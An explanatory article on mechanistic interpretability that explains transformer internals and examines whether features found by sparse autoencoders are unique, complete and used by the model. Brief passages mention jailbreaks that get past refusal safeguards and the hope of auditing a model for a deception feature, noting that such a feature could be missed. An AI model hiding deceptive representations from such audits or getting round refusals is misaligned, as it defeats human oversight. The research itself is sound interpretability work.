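# Whether named features and circuits in neural networks are modular units or artefacts of static snapshots

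## What features, circuits and modules are, and what is in dispute

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research, try to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs by examining the computation inside it. They mostly do this by naming parts of the network. A *feature* is, roughly, a pattern of internal activity that occurs with some property of the input, such as a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge. A *circuit* is a set of connected parts that together produce a particular behaviour. To find these parts, researchers usually record the network's internal numbers while it processes text, and look for structure in the recordings.

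Some researchers think these parts are real components, which the network uses much as a washing machine uses its pump. Others suspect that many of them are summaries whose boundaries depend on the method used to find them and on when the network was recorded. The disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what happens inside a network when it runs, and it is harder to follow because "feature", "circuit" and "module" each have more than one meaning.

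### One sentence through a transformer

Most of this work concerns *transformers*, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other current language models. A transformer takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. For example, given the text "Anna opened the door with her", a good model should assign a high probability to a word like "key".

The program splits the text into *tokens* (say one per word, so six) and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. According to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), each vector has hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. At this stage, the vector for "her" carries no information about Anna or the door.

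From here on, each of the six positions has a running vector, the *residual stream*. The network is a stack of layers, and every layer computes something from the residual stream and adds the result back in. If h stands for the residual stream as it enters a layer, then the layer performs two additions, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write in essence as:

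h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

(The equations leave out *normalisation*, a step that rescales the vectors before each operation.)

Attn, the attention step, moves information between positions. It has several *heads* that run in parallel. For the position "her", a head computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector from each position up to that point. A function then makes the comparison scores positive and makes them sum to one, which gives the head's *attention pattern*. The head takes a value vector from each of those positions, mixes them in the proportions of the pattern, and adds a transformed version of the mixture to the residual stream at "her". One head might give most of its weight to "opened" and "door", and the vector at "her" would then carry information about someone opening a door. Queries and keys determine where a head takes information from, and values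 and output weights separately determine what it copies.

The MLP step (for "multi-layer perceptron") has the form W₂σ(W₁h′ + b₁) + b₂. The matrix W₁ turns the vector at one position into a longer list of numbers, whose entries are the *neurons*. The function σ acts on each neuron separately. In the original transformer it was ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. W₂ then brings the list back to the length of the residual stream. The same operation runs separately at every position. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes MLP layers as processing information within a position and attention layers as moving it between positions. In the example, an MLP might combine "opening a door" and "with her" into something that favours tools for opening doors. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at "her"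 into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the scores are then converted into probabilities.

Layers only add to the residual stream, so the final vector is the sum of the original token vector and every later contribution. This lets a researcher examine how much each component contributed. The axes of the residual stream have no special status. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the whole space, rotate the matrices that interact with it to match, and get a model with identical behaviour.

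The matrices are the network's *weights*, which stay the same for every prompt once training ends. The network computes new residual-stream vectors, neuron values and attention patterns for each input. The numbers it computes at a given layer and position are its *activations* there. Most named features are patterns in activations. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) object in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that finding such patterns is one step removed from understanding the mechanism, because the weights and nonlinear functions implement the mechanism, while the activations are its inputs and outputs.

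### The several things called a feature

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, lists four things that researchers in the field call features. The first is a single neuron. The second is a direction in activation space, given by a fixed vector φ, where the product φᵀh measures how strongly the feature is present in the activation h. The third is an entry in the dictionary of a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small second network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active entries out of a very large set. The fourth is a node of any kind in a circuit. Sharkey and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by calling a dictionary entry a *latent*, which also leaves open whether the entry corresponds to anything in the model. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, prefer "feature" because they think it better conveys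 the computational role of these elements, a choice that assumes the elements do correspond to something in the model.

"Feature" can also mean either something inside the model, such as a neuron or a direction, or a property of the input, such as a curve, positive sentiment or the Golden Gate Bridge. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) separates these meanings using a distinction from the philosophy of mind. The internal item is the *vehicle* of a representation, and what it stands for is the *content*. A researcher can be right that a direction affects the output but wrong about its content. For example, a direction thought to stand for the Golden Gate Bridge might instead stand for landmarks in general, or for a style of travel writing.

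Features have proved hard to define strictly. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions. The first, any function of the input, would make "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". The second, any property that humans understand, would exclude, for example, an unfamiliar chemical structure that a protein-folding model had learned to detect. They provisionally adopted the third, properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admitted that it was slightly circular.

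More recent definitions differ in what they require of a feature. Joshi and colleagues define a feature as a subspace of the (possibly transformed) activation space and leave it to experiments to determine whether it means anything. Barez and colleagues define it as a geometric structure in activation space that both predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it. A direction that tracks French text but has no effect on the output is a feature under the first definition but not the second. Lewis Smith's essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) concerns a stronger notion, the "atom", which is a linear direction that has a specific function in the model and could be combined with other atoms to build any mechanism.

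Deep learning theorists define features differently, through the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights, as *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) explains. The inner product of these gradients for two inputs x and x′ gives a quantity K(x, x′), the neural tangent kernel, and "feature learning" means that K changes during training. This definition is mathematically exact but offers little help in finding out what the network has learned about a particular concept, such as doors.

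### Superposition

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, a property known as *polysemanticity*. A neuron therefore often doesn't correspond to a single feature, even though neurons are the obvious candidates because the architecture already supplies them. The leading explanation is *superposition*, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by representing them as overlapping directions.

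Elhage and colleagues' 2021 paper gives a reason to expect crowding in the residual stream. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the stream has received output from 100 times as many neurons as it has dimensions.

Elhage and colleagues illustrated the idea in 2022 with small networks that had to store five artificial features in two dimensions. When the features are usually present, the network represents the two most important ones at right angles and drops the other three. When each is absent 80% of the time, four fit, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, all five fit, as the corners of a pentagon, but they interfere with one another. Neighbouring corners of a regular pentagon lie 72 degrees apart, so when one feature is active at strength 1, a measurement along its neighbour's direction gives cos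 72°, about 0.31, although the neighbour is absent. The two far corners give about −0.81, which a ReLU sets to zero. If features are rare enough, they seldom interfere, and the benefit of storing more of them outweighs the errors. This trade-off improves quickly as dimensions are added, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

In a model that works like this, researchers can't find the features by examining neurons one by one. They have to infer the features, which requires an assumption, usually that only a few are active at a time. Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress, because the polysemantic neurons it predicts can also arise in other ways.

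### Circuits and modules

Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of the graph of everything a network computes for an input. Its nodes are components (attention heads, MLP layers) or features, and its edges are flows of information between them. In practice, researchers use the term for two different things. A *capability-level* circuit is a minimal set of components that reproduces some skill over a whole dataset of prompts, such as many sentences in which somebody does something with a tool. A *query-level* circuit describes how features led to one output on one prompt, such as "key" after "Anna opened the door with her".

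In an older usage, circuits are part of the weights. Elhage and colleagues (2021) used "query-key circuit" to mean a product of weight matrices in an attention head. This product is the same for every prompt, although the attention pattern it produces depends on the text.

A *module* here is a part whose function one can change or remove while leaving the other functions largely intact. A car's radio is a module, but its battery is much less of one, because removing it also stops the lights and the starter. Modularity is therefore a matter of degree, and there are several ways to measure it. Engineers also use the word for any block they wrote as a separate unit, such as an "attention module", but this usage refers to the network's design, not to how its functions came to be distributed over the blocks during training.

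The definition of a circuit does not require it to be a module. The heads that fetch "door" for the word "her" could also take part in many other behaviours, and the circuit diagram for this prompt would look the same whether or not they did.

### Three ways to freeze a network

A *snapshot* is a description of a network that the researcher has held fixed in some respect. Researchers commonly do this in three ways, and a criticism of one may not apply to the others.

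The most common freeze is to a single token position. A model with 50 layers produces 300 residual-stream vectors for the six-token prompt, one for each layer and position. A standard SAE takes one of these vectors and describes it without reference to the vectors before or after it. (Other approaches are possible, and old: Barez and colleagues recall that in 1991 Elman followed the path of a small network's internal state as it went through a sentence word by word.)

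Methods that trace a whole prompt instead cover all the positions but hold some computed quantities constant. Ameisen and colleagues build attribution graphs, which chart how latents contribute to each other and to the output. They fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values for the prompt being traced, and replace the MLP layers with a learned substitute. The direct effect of one latent on another is then linear, so contributions add up. A graph for the example could show that information passed from "door" to "her", but not why the head attended to "door". Ameisen and colleagues liken their model of the prompt to a Taylor approximation, which matches a curve near one point and departs from it further away.

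Finally, almost every analysis examines a single *checkpoint*, a copy of the weights saved at one moment in training, usually the end. A checkpoint doesn't show how a part formed, or whether it drifted or merged with another along the way. Sharkey and colleagues suggest that studying how networks develop during training might give better ways of dividing them up than current methods do.

### Four claims about one part

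A researcher who reports "the feature for X" may be making up to four claims, each of which needs its own evidence. Researchers test these claims mostly by intervening on the network. *Ablation* removes or neutralises a part, *activation patching* copies activations from one run into another, and *steering* adds a direction to the activations to change the output.

| Claim | How to test it | What a pass leaves open |
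|---|---|---|
| Another analysis would find the part again | Repeat the search with a new random start, other data or a different dictionary size | Whether the model does anything with it |
| The model's later computation uses it | Ablate it or patch it, and measure the output | What else depends on it |
| One can change it without disturbing the rest | Change it, and measure unrelated behaviours | Whether this holds on kinds of text nobody tried |
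| Its role stays the same across contexts | Repeat the tests on other topics, lengths and positions | Whether other parts do the same job |

A part can pass one of these tests and fail another. Every analysis might find a direction for French text that no later layer uses. The model might rely heavily on a structure that one dictionary splits into two latents and another into five, so that no single latent appears in both. A direction for "key" might work as expected in stories about doors but do something else in a passage about music. A constant role has been a requirement of the theory from early on. Elhage and colleagues (2022) call a representation *decomposable* when each feature's meaning does not depend on the values of the others, and they consider this the most important property.

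Joshi and colleagues use a model's refusal of harmful requests to show how easily the claims are confused. If the activations at some layer predict refusal, that shows only that refusal is decodable there, since an earlier layer might drive both the activations and the refusal. If replacing those activations changes how often the model refuses, then intervening at that point has an effect under the conditions tested. The researcher still has not shown that this is *the* refusal mechanism, or that it will hold against new *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. In each case several explanations fit the evidence equally well, and naming the part means choosing one of them. The following sections apply the four tests to features, circuits, modules and weights.

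*Reification* means treating a label or a statistical summary as a thing that exists and acts in the system. A researcher reifies a latent by moving from "this latent is active on text about bridges" to "the model's bridge concept produced this answer" without a test in between. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) points out that being able to label a feature does not establish that the label captures the feature's computational role.

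How much a failed test matters depends on what the researcher expected to find. Sharkey and colleagues describe the aim as carving a network "at its joints", which suggests that there is one correct way to divide it. If so, two analyses that produce different parts cannot both be right. Williams and colleagues question that assumption. Biologists study cells, organs and whole organisms without asking which is the true division of an animal, and on their view a decomposition of a network is good if it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand. Someone who holds this view can accept two dictionaries that disagree. On either view, a dictionary fails if its entries don't help predict what happens when someone intervenes on them.

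## Whether sparse autoencoders find one true list of features

Many researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to list the features that a model stores in superposition. Some hoped that a large enough SAE would recover all of a model's true features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) calls such a list *canonical* and requires it to be unique, complete and made up of atomic features, which don't break down into simpler ones. SAEs have done badly on all three conditions, though their failure on uniqueness now looks milder than it did at first.

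### Training an SAE

SAE's *encoder* takes an activation h, from one layer and one token position, and computes a code z. Its *decoder* turns the code back into an approximation of h, written ĥ:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = Dz + b_dec

The matrix D is the dictionary, and each of its columns is a direction in activation space. Each column belongs to one latent, whose entry in z sets how much of that direction to add. A dictionary usually has many more latents than h has entries. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, h has 768 entries, and the SAEs that Leask and colleagues trained on it had up to 98,304 latents. The function σ sets most entries of z to zero, so only a few dozen latents are active at once.

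Training adjusts the matrices and biases (the two b terms) to minimise this loss, averaged over many millions of activations:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λS(z)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which discourages the use of many latents, and λ sets its weight. In the simplest version, σ is ReLU and S(z) is the L1 penalty, the sum of the entries of z. Training could shrink this sum without changing the reconstruction by making z smaller and the columns of D longer, so researchers fix each column's length at 1. A *TopK* SAE replaces the penalty with a hard limit, keeping the k largest entries of z and setting the rest to zero. *BatchTopK* applies the limit to a whole batch, so some inputs can use more latents than others, and *JumpReLU* learns a separate cut-off for each latent. In all of these, the loss treats every token position as a separate example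 and doesn't depend on what the model later does with h.

The list that comes out depends on the size of the dictionary and on the penalty. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a model that represents three colours and three shapes. To put numbers on it, suppose that each of the six properties has its own direction of length 1, that all six are at right angles, and that the activation for a blue square is "blue" plus "square". Ignoring the biases, here are three dictionaries that an SAE could learn:

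| Dictionary | Latents active for a blue square | Squared error | Sum of z | Loss at λ = 0 | Loss at λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 latents, one per colour | 1 | 0.67 | 1.15 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| 6 latents, one per colour and one per shape | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 9 latents, one per combination | 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 0 | 0.28 |

With only three latents, the lowest average squared error any dictionary can reach is 0.67. One dictionary that reaches it has a latent for each colour with the average of the three shapes mixed in, so the code records that something is blue but not that it is square. Three shape latents with the average colour mixed in do equally well. With nine latents available and no penalty, the nine combinations and the six separate properties have the same loss. At λ = 0.2 the combinations have the lower loss, because one activation of √2 adds less to the penalty than two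 activations of 1. (Shrinking the activations a little lowers both losses but doesn't change their order.) At λ = 2 the penalty is so heavy that the six-latent SAE has its lowest loss when every latent stays at zero.

So the same activations support at least three different lists, and the loss can't show which of them, if any, matches the parts the model computes with. However, SAEs can recover known features under good conditions. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports that SAEs trained on artificial data made from known directions recovered those directions almost perfectly, provided there were enough latents and the penalty fell within a middle range. With a real model, nobody knows the right number of latents or the right penalty in advance.

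### What a larger dictionary adds

Researchers noticed early that when they enlarged a dictionary, one broad latent often split into several narrower ones, an effect they call *feature splitting*. Leask and colleagues cite an earlier example in which a small SAE had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. A larger SAE had three, for letters, digits and encoded text within base64.

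Unlike splitting, which leaves the broad category intact as the sum of its parts, *feature absorption* leaves a general latent that misses some members of its category. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, describe an SAE with a general latent for words that start with L and a specific one for the token "lion". The direction for "lion" can include the starts-with-L direction, and the SAE then uses one fewer active latent by leaving the general one off whenever "lion" appears. The general latent would fire on "lamp" and "letter" but not on "lion". A researcher who read the examples it fires on would label it "starts with L", which would be wrong for exceptions those examples don't show.

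If latents only split, larger dictionaries would describe the same information more finely. Leask and colleagues developed *SAE stitching* to test whether larger dictionaries also contain new information. Because ĥ is a sum of contributions from individual latents, they can add the contribution of a latent from a large SAE to a small SAE's sum and measure the error again. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the small SAE lacked, and they call it *novel*. If the error rises, the latent duplicates information the small SAE already had, and they call it a *reconstruction latent*. In the toy example, adding a "blue square" latent to the dictionary of separate colours and shapes produces twice the correct activation, and the squared error rises from 0 to 2. One can swap reconstruction latents for their counterparts in the small SAE, but not add them on top.

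Testing every combination would have taken too long, so the researchers sorted latents by *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between two directions (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles). In GPT-2, latents whose nearest counterpart had a cosine below 0.7 tended to reduce the error. An SAE with 1,536 latents had 657 with no close counterpart in an SAE with 768. One was for the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE had cosines of only about 0.3. On text where that latent was active, the smaller SAE's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger SAE's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52. The smaller SAE was therefore incomplete. Every other SAE they trained was probably incomplete too, because across the eight sizes, from 768 latents to 98,304, the error fell at each doubling, from 2.72 to 1.14, without levelling off.

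Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller SAE at once, as "blue square" resembles both "blue" and "square". To take such latents apart, Leask and colleagues trained a *meta-SAE*, an SAE whose training data are the dictionary directions of another SAE. Theirs had 2,304 meta-latents and described each of 49,152 latents with about four of them on average. The best-known example is a latent that is active on mentions of Albert Einstein. Its decomposition has the form

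D_Einstein ≈ a₁·(science and scientists) + a₂·(famous people) + a₃·(space and astronomy) + a₄·(German) + a₅·(electricity) + a₆·(words starting with a capital E)

where the a's are the activations of the meta-latents. The large SAE can describe the word "Einstein" with one active latent, and a coarser dictionary needs about six for the same job. The meta-latents also closely resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size, so the large dictionary's "Einstein" seems to be a bundle of entries from the small one.

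This is good evidence that latents in large SAEs aren't atomic, but weaker evidence about what they consist of. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. A language model given descriptions of a latent's meta-latents picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, against 20% by chance. But the four wrong options were random latents, so a loose similarity of topic would often have been enough. And a meta-SAE is trained to favour sparse descriptions, like any other SAE, so "science and scientists" might also be divisible into smaller features.

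### The same SAE with another random seed

The direct way to test uniqueness is to train an SAE twice. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on an MLP layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model. The two runs used the same eight billion tokens in the same order and differed only in the *seed*, which determines the random starting weights.

Latents have no natural order, so Paulo and Belrose first paired up the two lists with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They ran it once on the encoder's directions and once on the decoder's, and counted a latent as *shared* if both runs gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time. By this test, the two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, shared 30%.

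Some of the unmatched latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 in an automatic test of how well it predicted the latent's activity. The latent it was paired with in the other SAE had nothing to do with law, and their similarity was only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose then added SAEs trained from seven more seeds. On average, about 35% of an SAE's latents still had no match in any of the other eight.

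Larger dictionaries agreed less, as did TopK SAEs with a larger k, while longer training increased agreement. SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of small L1 dictionaries on GPT-2 had reported that over 90% of latents were shared. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the loss, which has many local optima. In the toy example, the three-latent dictionaries for colours and shapes have the same loss, so the starting weights could decide which one the SAE learns. They conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up activation space, not a list of the features the model truly uses.

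The 30% figure is easy to over-interpret, because a cosine of 0.7 is a strict test and many latents that fail it still have a partial counterpart. In 768 dimensions, the closest of 32,768 random directions to a given direction has a cosine of about 0.15 with it. Even the Pythia latents whose encoder and decoder pairings disagreed had an average similarity of 0.33 to their partners.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the seed. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a match, meaning a latent whose dictionary direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original. They call the roughly 52% of latents with a match in at least 95% of the runs *stable*, and the roughly 10% with a match in at most 5% of runs *unstable*.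 Their match rates are higher than Paulo and Belrose's, partly because the dictionaries were smaller and the test ignored the encoder.

Gerasimov and colleagues also removed random sets of latents from the SAE's reconstruction, taking out four unstable latents for every stable one because unstable latents fire less often (on 0.18% of tokens against 0.44%). Removing the stable latents still did far more damage, both to the reconstruction and to the model's next-word predictions when the reconstruction replaced the real activation. Automatically written descriptions of unstable latents mentioned substrings 39% of the time, against 11% for stable latents. So a large part of what varies between seeds is rare spelling and punctuation patterns that have little effect on the output.

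They also compared types of SAE on the same layer:

| Type of SAE | Average active latents | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| HierarchicalTopK (nested) | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The most stable type reconstructs the activations worst, so a researcher can't simply switch to ReLU and get reproducibility for free.

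Gerasimov and colleagues found that the directions of the unstable latents fall in much the same region of activation space in every run. This region has fewer effective dimensions than the one the stable latents occupy, and each SAE divides it up differently. They reproduced the effect with artificial data in 32 dimensions, in which 80 features pointed in all directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run. They also recovered the plane, but each latent in it reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Gerasimov and colleagues say that this mechanism can produce unstable latents but may not explain all of those in real models.

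*PhysSAE* (2026) reports a similar contrast between individual latents and the overall pattern in networks trained to solve physics equations. Latents from SAEs trained with different seeds had an average similarity of only about 0.35, but the measure of where causal effects were localised stayed stable across networks trained from different seeds.

### How much the training data matters

The latents an SAE learns also depend on how many activations it trains on. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on between 5 million and 50 million activations. They compared these with reference SAEs trained on 500 million, using the encoder-and-decoder test from Paulo and Belrose that *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) also uses. For a BatchTopK SAE on Google's Gemma 2 2B, the share of latents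 that matched the reference was 2% at 5 million activations, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. For a ReLU SAE, the share rose from 28% to 47%. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million activations, when almost none of the BatchTopK latents matched, so a good reconstruction score is very weak evidence that another run would find the same latents.

The two BatchTopK dictionaries at 5 million were somewhat related. For 67% of the latents, matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave the same partner in the reference, even though the directions were mostly too far apart to count as a match. Latents paired this way can still have different meanings. In one pair from the ReLU SAEs, with a similarity of around 0.5, the latent from the small run was for medical topics such as cancer, and its partner was for mathematical expressions and code. In two of the three example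 pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list, the latents have the same position in both dictionaries. This would almost never happen by chance, so the runs probably started from the same weights. If so, the change of data was enough to make them diverge.

The choice of activations also mattered. When Ghosh and colleagues selected activations that were as different from one another as possible, their sample contained more large activations than a random one. The resulting latents had better automatic descriptions in 79% of comparisons, but the SAEs reconstructed the original activations less well.

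When Gerasimov and colleagues trained their TopK SAEs on more data, up to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell but levelled off at about 8%.

### When the dictionary is stable but the descriptions aren't

Two training runs that produce the same dictionary can still encode the same activation differently. If a dictionary contains "blue", "square" and "blue square", a blue square can be encoded exactly with either the first two latents or the third alone. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that, for some dictionaries, two SAE encoders can reconstruct equally well but activate different latents on some inputs. The paper calls an SAE nearly *identifiable* if independent training runs, given unlimited data, are guaranteed to produce approximately the same dictionary and codes, apart from the order and sign of the latents.

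Their main theorem gives conditions under which this holds. The reconstruction error has to be low, latents have to occur in varied enough combinations and strengths, and the latents active on any two inputs have to be nearly at right angles to one another. The last condition has the form

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for every code z built from those latents, where δ is small. The dictionary with "blue", "square" and "blue square" fails it badly. Take the code with 1 for "blue", 1 for "square" and −√2 for "blue square". Its squared length is 4, but Dz is zero, so δ would have to be 1. Whenever some combination of latents cancels out like this, one can add it to a code without changing the reconstruction.

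Nelson and colleagues designed SAEs to meet the conditions, with codes that can be negative, an extra penalty on overlapping latents, and an encoder that refines its answer over several steps. These SAEs worked almost perfectly on artificial data. In the simpler of two tests, the overlap between the sets of active latents in two runs rose from 11% for a standard TopK SAE to 99.7%. On Pythia 160M, the standard SAE had an overlap of 40%, although its dictionaries had an average similarity of 0.81. The version that only allowed negative codes reached 63%, but the full version had an overlap of only 38%, despite having the lowest reconstruction error. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck before it reaches the good solution. Another possibility is that the real activations, unlike the artificial data, aren't sparse sums of fixed directions.

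### Circles and other curves

Fixed directions look like the wrong kind of unit for days of the week. When a language model processes the names of the days, the activations form a ring, with Sunday next to Monday. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied rings like this and other curved shapes, which they call *manifolds*, in Llama 3.1 8B. Years, ages, temperatures and colours also form curves or surfaces on which neighbouring points have similar meanings. The shapes affect the output. When the researchers gradually moved an activation from the centre of the Wednesday activations to the centre of the Thursday ones, the model's probabilities changed smoothly.

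A circle lies in a plane, and a standard SAE needs at least three latents to cover a plane because its activations can't be negative. Three directions 120 degrees apart are enough, since every point of the circle is a sum of non-negative multiples of the two nearest directions. A second SAE could learn the same three directions turned by 60 degrees. It would reconstruct the circle just as well, but each of its directions would be 60 degrees from the nearest one in the first SAE, a cosine similarity of 0.5. A test with a threshold of 0.7 would find no matches between the two SAEs, although both represent the same circle.

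Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways an SAE can represent such a shape. In *capture*, a small fixed group of latents covers the whole shape, and the same group is active at every point. In *shattering*, each latent responds to its own stretch of the curve, such as one day of the week, and is inactive elsewhere. In *dilution*, which is between the two, many latents overlap, some specific to part of the shape and some not. They trained five types of SAE on one layer of the model and measured how many latents it took to reconstruct each shape. On average across shapes and SAE types, this number was well above the number of dimensions the shape occupies, so the SAEs were mostly diluting. For the shape representing calendar years, most of the SAEs had latents for the final digit, which fired once every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade.

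None of these latents alone shows that the model represents time as a line or the week as a ring, so Bhalla and colleagues looked for groups. They fitted an *Ising model*, borrowed from physics, to estimate how strongly each pair of latents tends to be active together or to exclude each other, after controlling for all the other latents. Grouping latents by these couplings recovered the temperature and colour shapes without labels, and revealed a new one for degrees of uncertainty in scientific measurements. Grouping them by the similarity of their directions didn't work, because two latents on different parts of a ring can point in quite different directions. Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge that their method is still unreliable when latents respond to several things at once, and call it a workaround until somebody builds a tool that looks for shapes directly.

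They also suggest that SAEs differ between seeds because each run covers the same curve with a different set of latents. The circle example shows that this can happen, but it's unclear how much of the instability it explains. The unstable latents that Gerasimov and colleagues found were mostly rare fragments of spelling and punctuation, which don't seem to form a curve as calendar terms do.

### SAEs trained on random networks

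A different worry is that an SAE would produce a plausible list of features from almost anything. Heap and colleagues tested this by training SAEs on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers, so the models had learned nothing. They then had a language model describe a sample of latents from each SAE. To score each description, a program marked tokens in a passage, and a language model judged from the description whether the latent was active on those tokens.

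The scores for random and trained networks were similar in many settings, especially in the larger models (up to 6.9 billion parameters). A further control gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, and the scores dropped to near chance, so the scoring detects something other than learning.

A likely explanation is that a random network still passes on the structure of its input. If an activation x is a sparse sum of directions, x = Dz, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but leaves the sparse code z the same, so an SAE can still find it. Text contains plenty of sparse structure, such as which token is present. Heap and colleagues found that latents from random networks tended to fire on one or a few specific tokens at every depth. In trained networks, latents in later layers fired on a wider variety of tokens, as expected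 if they represented something more abstract.

The random-network control shows that a latent can have a good description without being a product of training. It doesn't rule out that SAEs find more in trained models than in random ones, and Heap and colleagues say this explicitly. A latent that fires on the token "lion" in a random network correctly describes the activations, but the description is trivial.

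Reproducibility distinguishes trained models from randomly initialised ones. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable latents collapsed, though the automatic descriptions still scored well. This is a little puzzling given Heap and colleagues' result, because a latent for a single token ought to be easy to find twice, but the two groups used different models and SAE settings. Either way, the stable latents in trained models are hard to dismiss as an artefact of the SAE.

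### Keeping the stable part, nesting, and using several dictionaries

One response to unstable latents is to keep only the stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from SAEs trained with many different seeds, removed duplicates, and built a new SAE from the latents that recurred most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed the activations about as well as a normal SAE. The method requires many training runs. The further training also made some of the latents less reproducible again, which suggests that the unstable directions help somewhat with reconstruction.

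*Matryoshka* SAEs address splitting and absorption during training by nesting groups of latents. In Ghosh and colleagues' version with 16,384 latents, the first 512 have to reconstruct the activation on their own, then the first 1,536, and so on up to the full dictionary. The first group has little room for latents as specific as "lion", so a "starts with L" latent in that group has to fire on "lion" as well. Later groups can then add detail. HierarchicalTopK instead nests the number of active latents. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, 72% of its latents were stable, against 52% for TopK, with slightly worse reconstruction. Nesting still doesn't make a circle into a single unit, as Bhalla and colleagues' study of curves included Matryoshka SAEs among its five types.

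Another response is to give up on a single list. Leask and colleagues recommend trying dictionaries of several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. A researcher studying how a model answers chemistry questions may need a large dictionary with latents for individual elements, while a small one is better for finding out whether a text is about science at all. If a decomposition only has to suit its purpose, as Williams and colleagues hold, it doesn't matter that "Einstein" is one latent in one dictionary and six in another, as long as both dictionaries help predict what the model does.

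Whether SAEs find one true list of features matters to anyone who wants to show that a model lacks a particular feature. Paulo and Belrose recall the hope that researchers could list every feature in a model and use the list to check a property such as "the model will never lie". If a dictionary has no latent for deception, the model may have no such feature, but another seed or a larger dictionary might have produced one. The model might also represent deception as a curve that the SAE has spread over many latents whose names don't suggest deception.

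## Whether the features found are the ones the model uses

A latent can reappear in every training run and still play no part in what the model does next. Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, see a basic flaw in training SAEs on one layer without regard to how later layers use it. They argue that this is likely to yield *features of the activations*, which describe patterns in that layer's activations as briefly as possible. Researchers want *features of the model*, the parts the model itself computes with, which give the simplest causal graph of the whole network, with few connections and separate parts for separate jobs.

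### How the two can come apart

Suppose a network estimates the price of a house by adding a fixed amount per square metre and a fixed amount per bedroom. Large houses tend to have more bedrooms, so an SAE could well find latents for "small flat", "family house" and "mansion". The network has no such categories. It treats size and number of bedrooms independently, never uses the correlation between them, and would price a mansion with one bedroom with the same formula. Real text contains far more regularities than any network can learn to use, and many of them are still present in the activations, as they were in Heap and colleagues' random networks.

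Even when the model does use a curve, it may divide the curve differently from the SAE. Suppose the activations lie along a curve in ten dimensions, and an SAE covers it with 500 latents, one for each short stretch. The model might use only 100 directions, dividing most of the curve coarsely and the few stretches that matter for the output finely. Most of the 500 latents would then match none of the 100 directions. An SAE trained on the activations entering GPT-2 Small's first layer does produce a set of latents like this, which together cover a token's position in the text.

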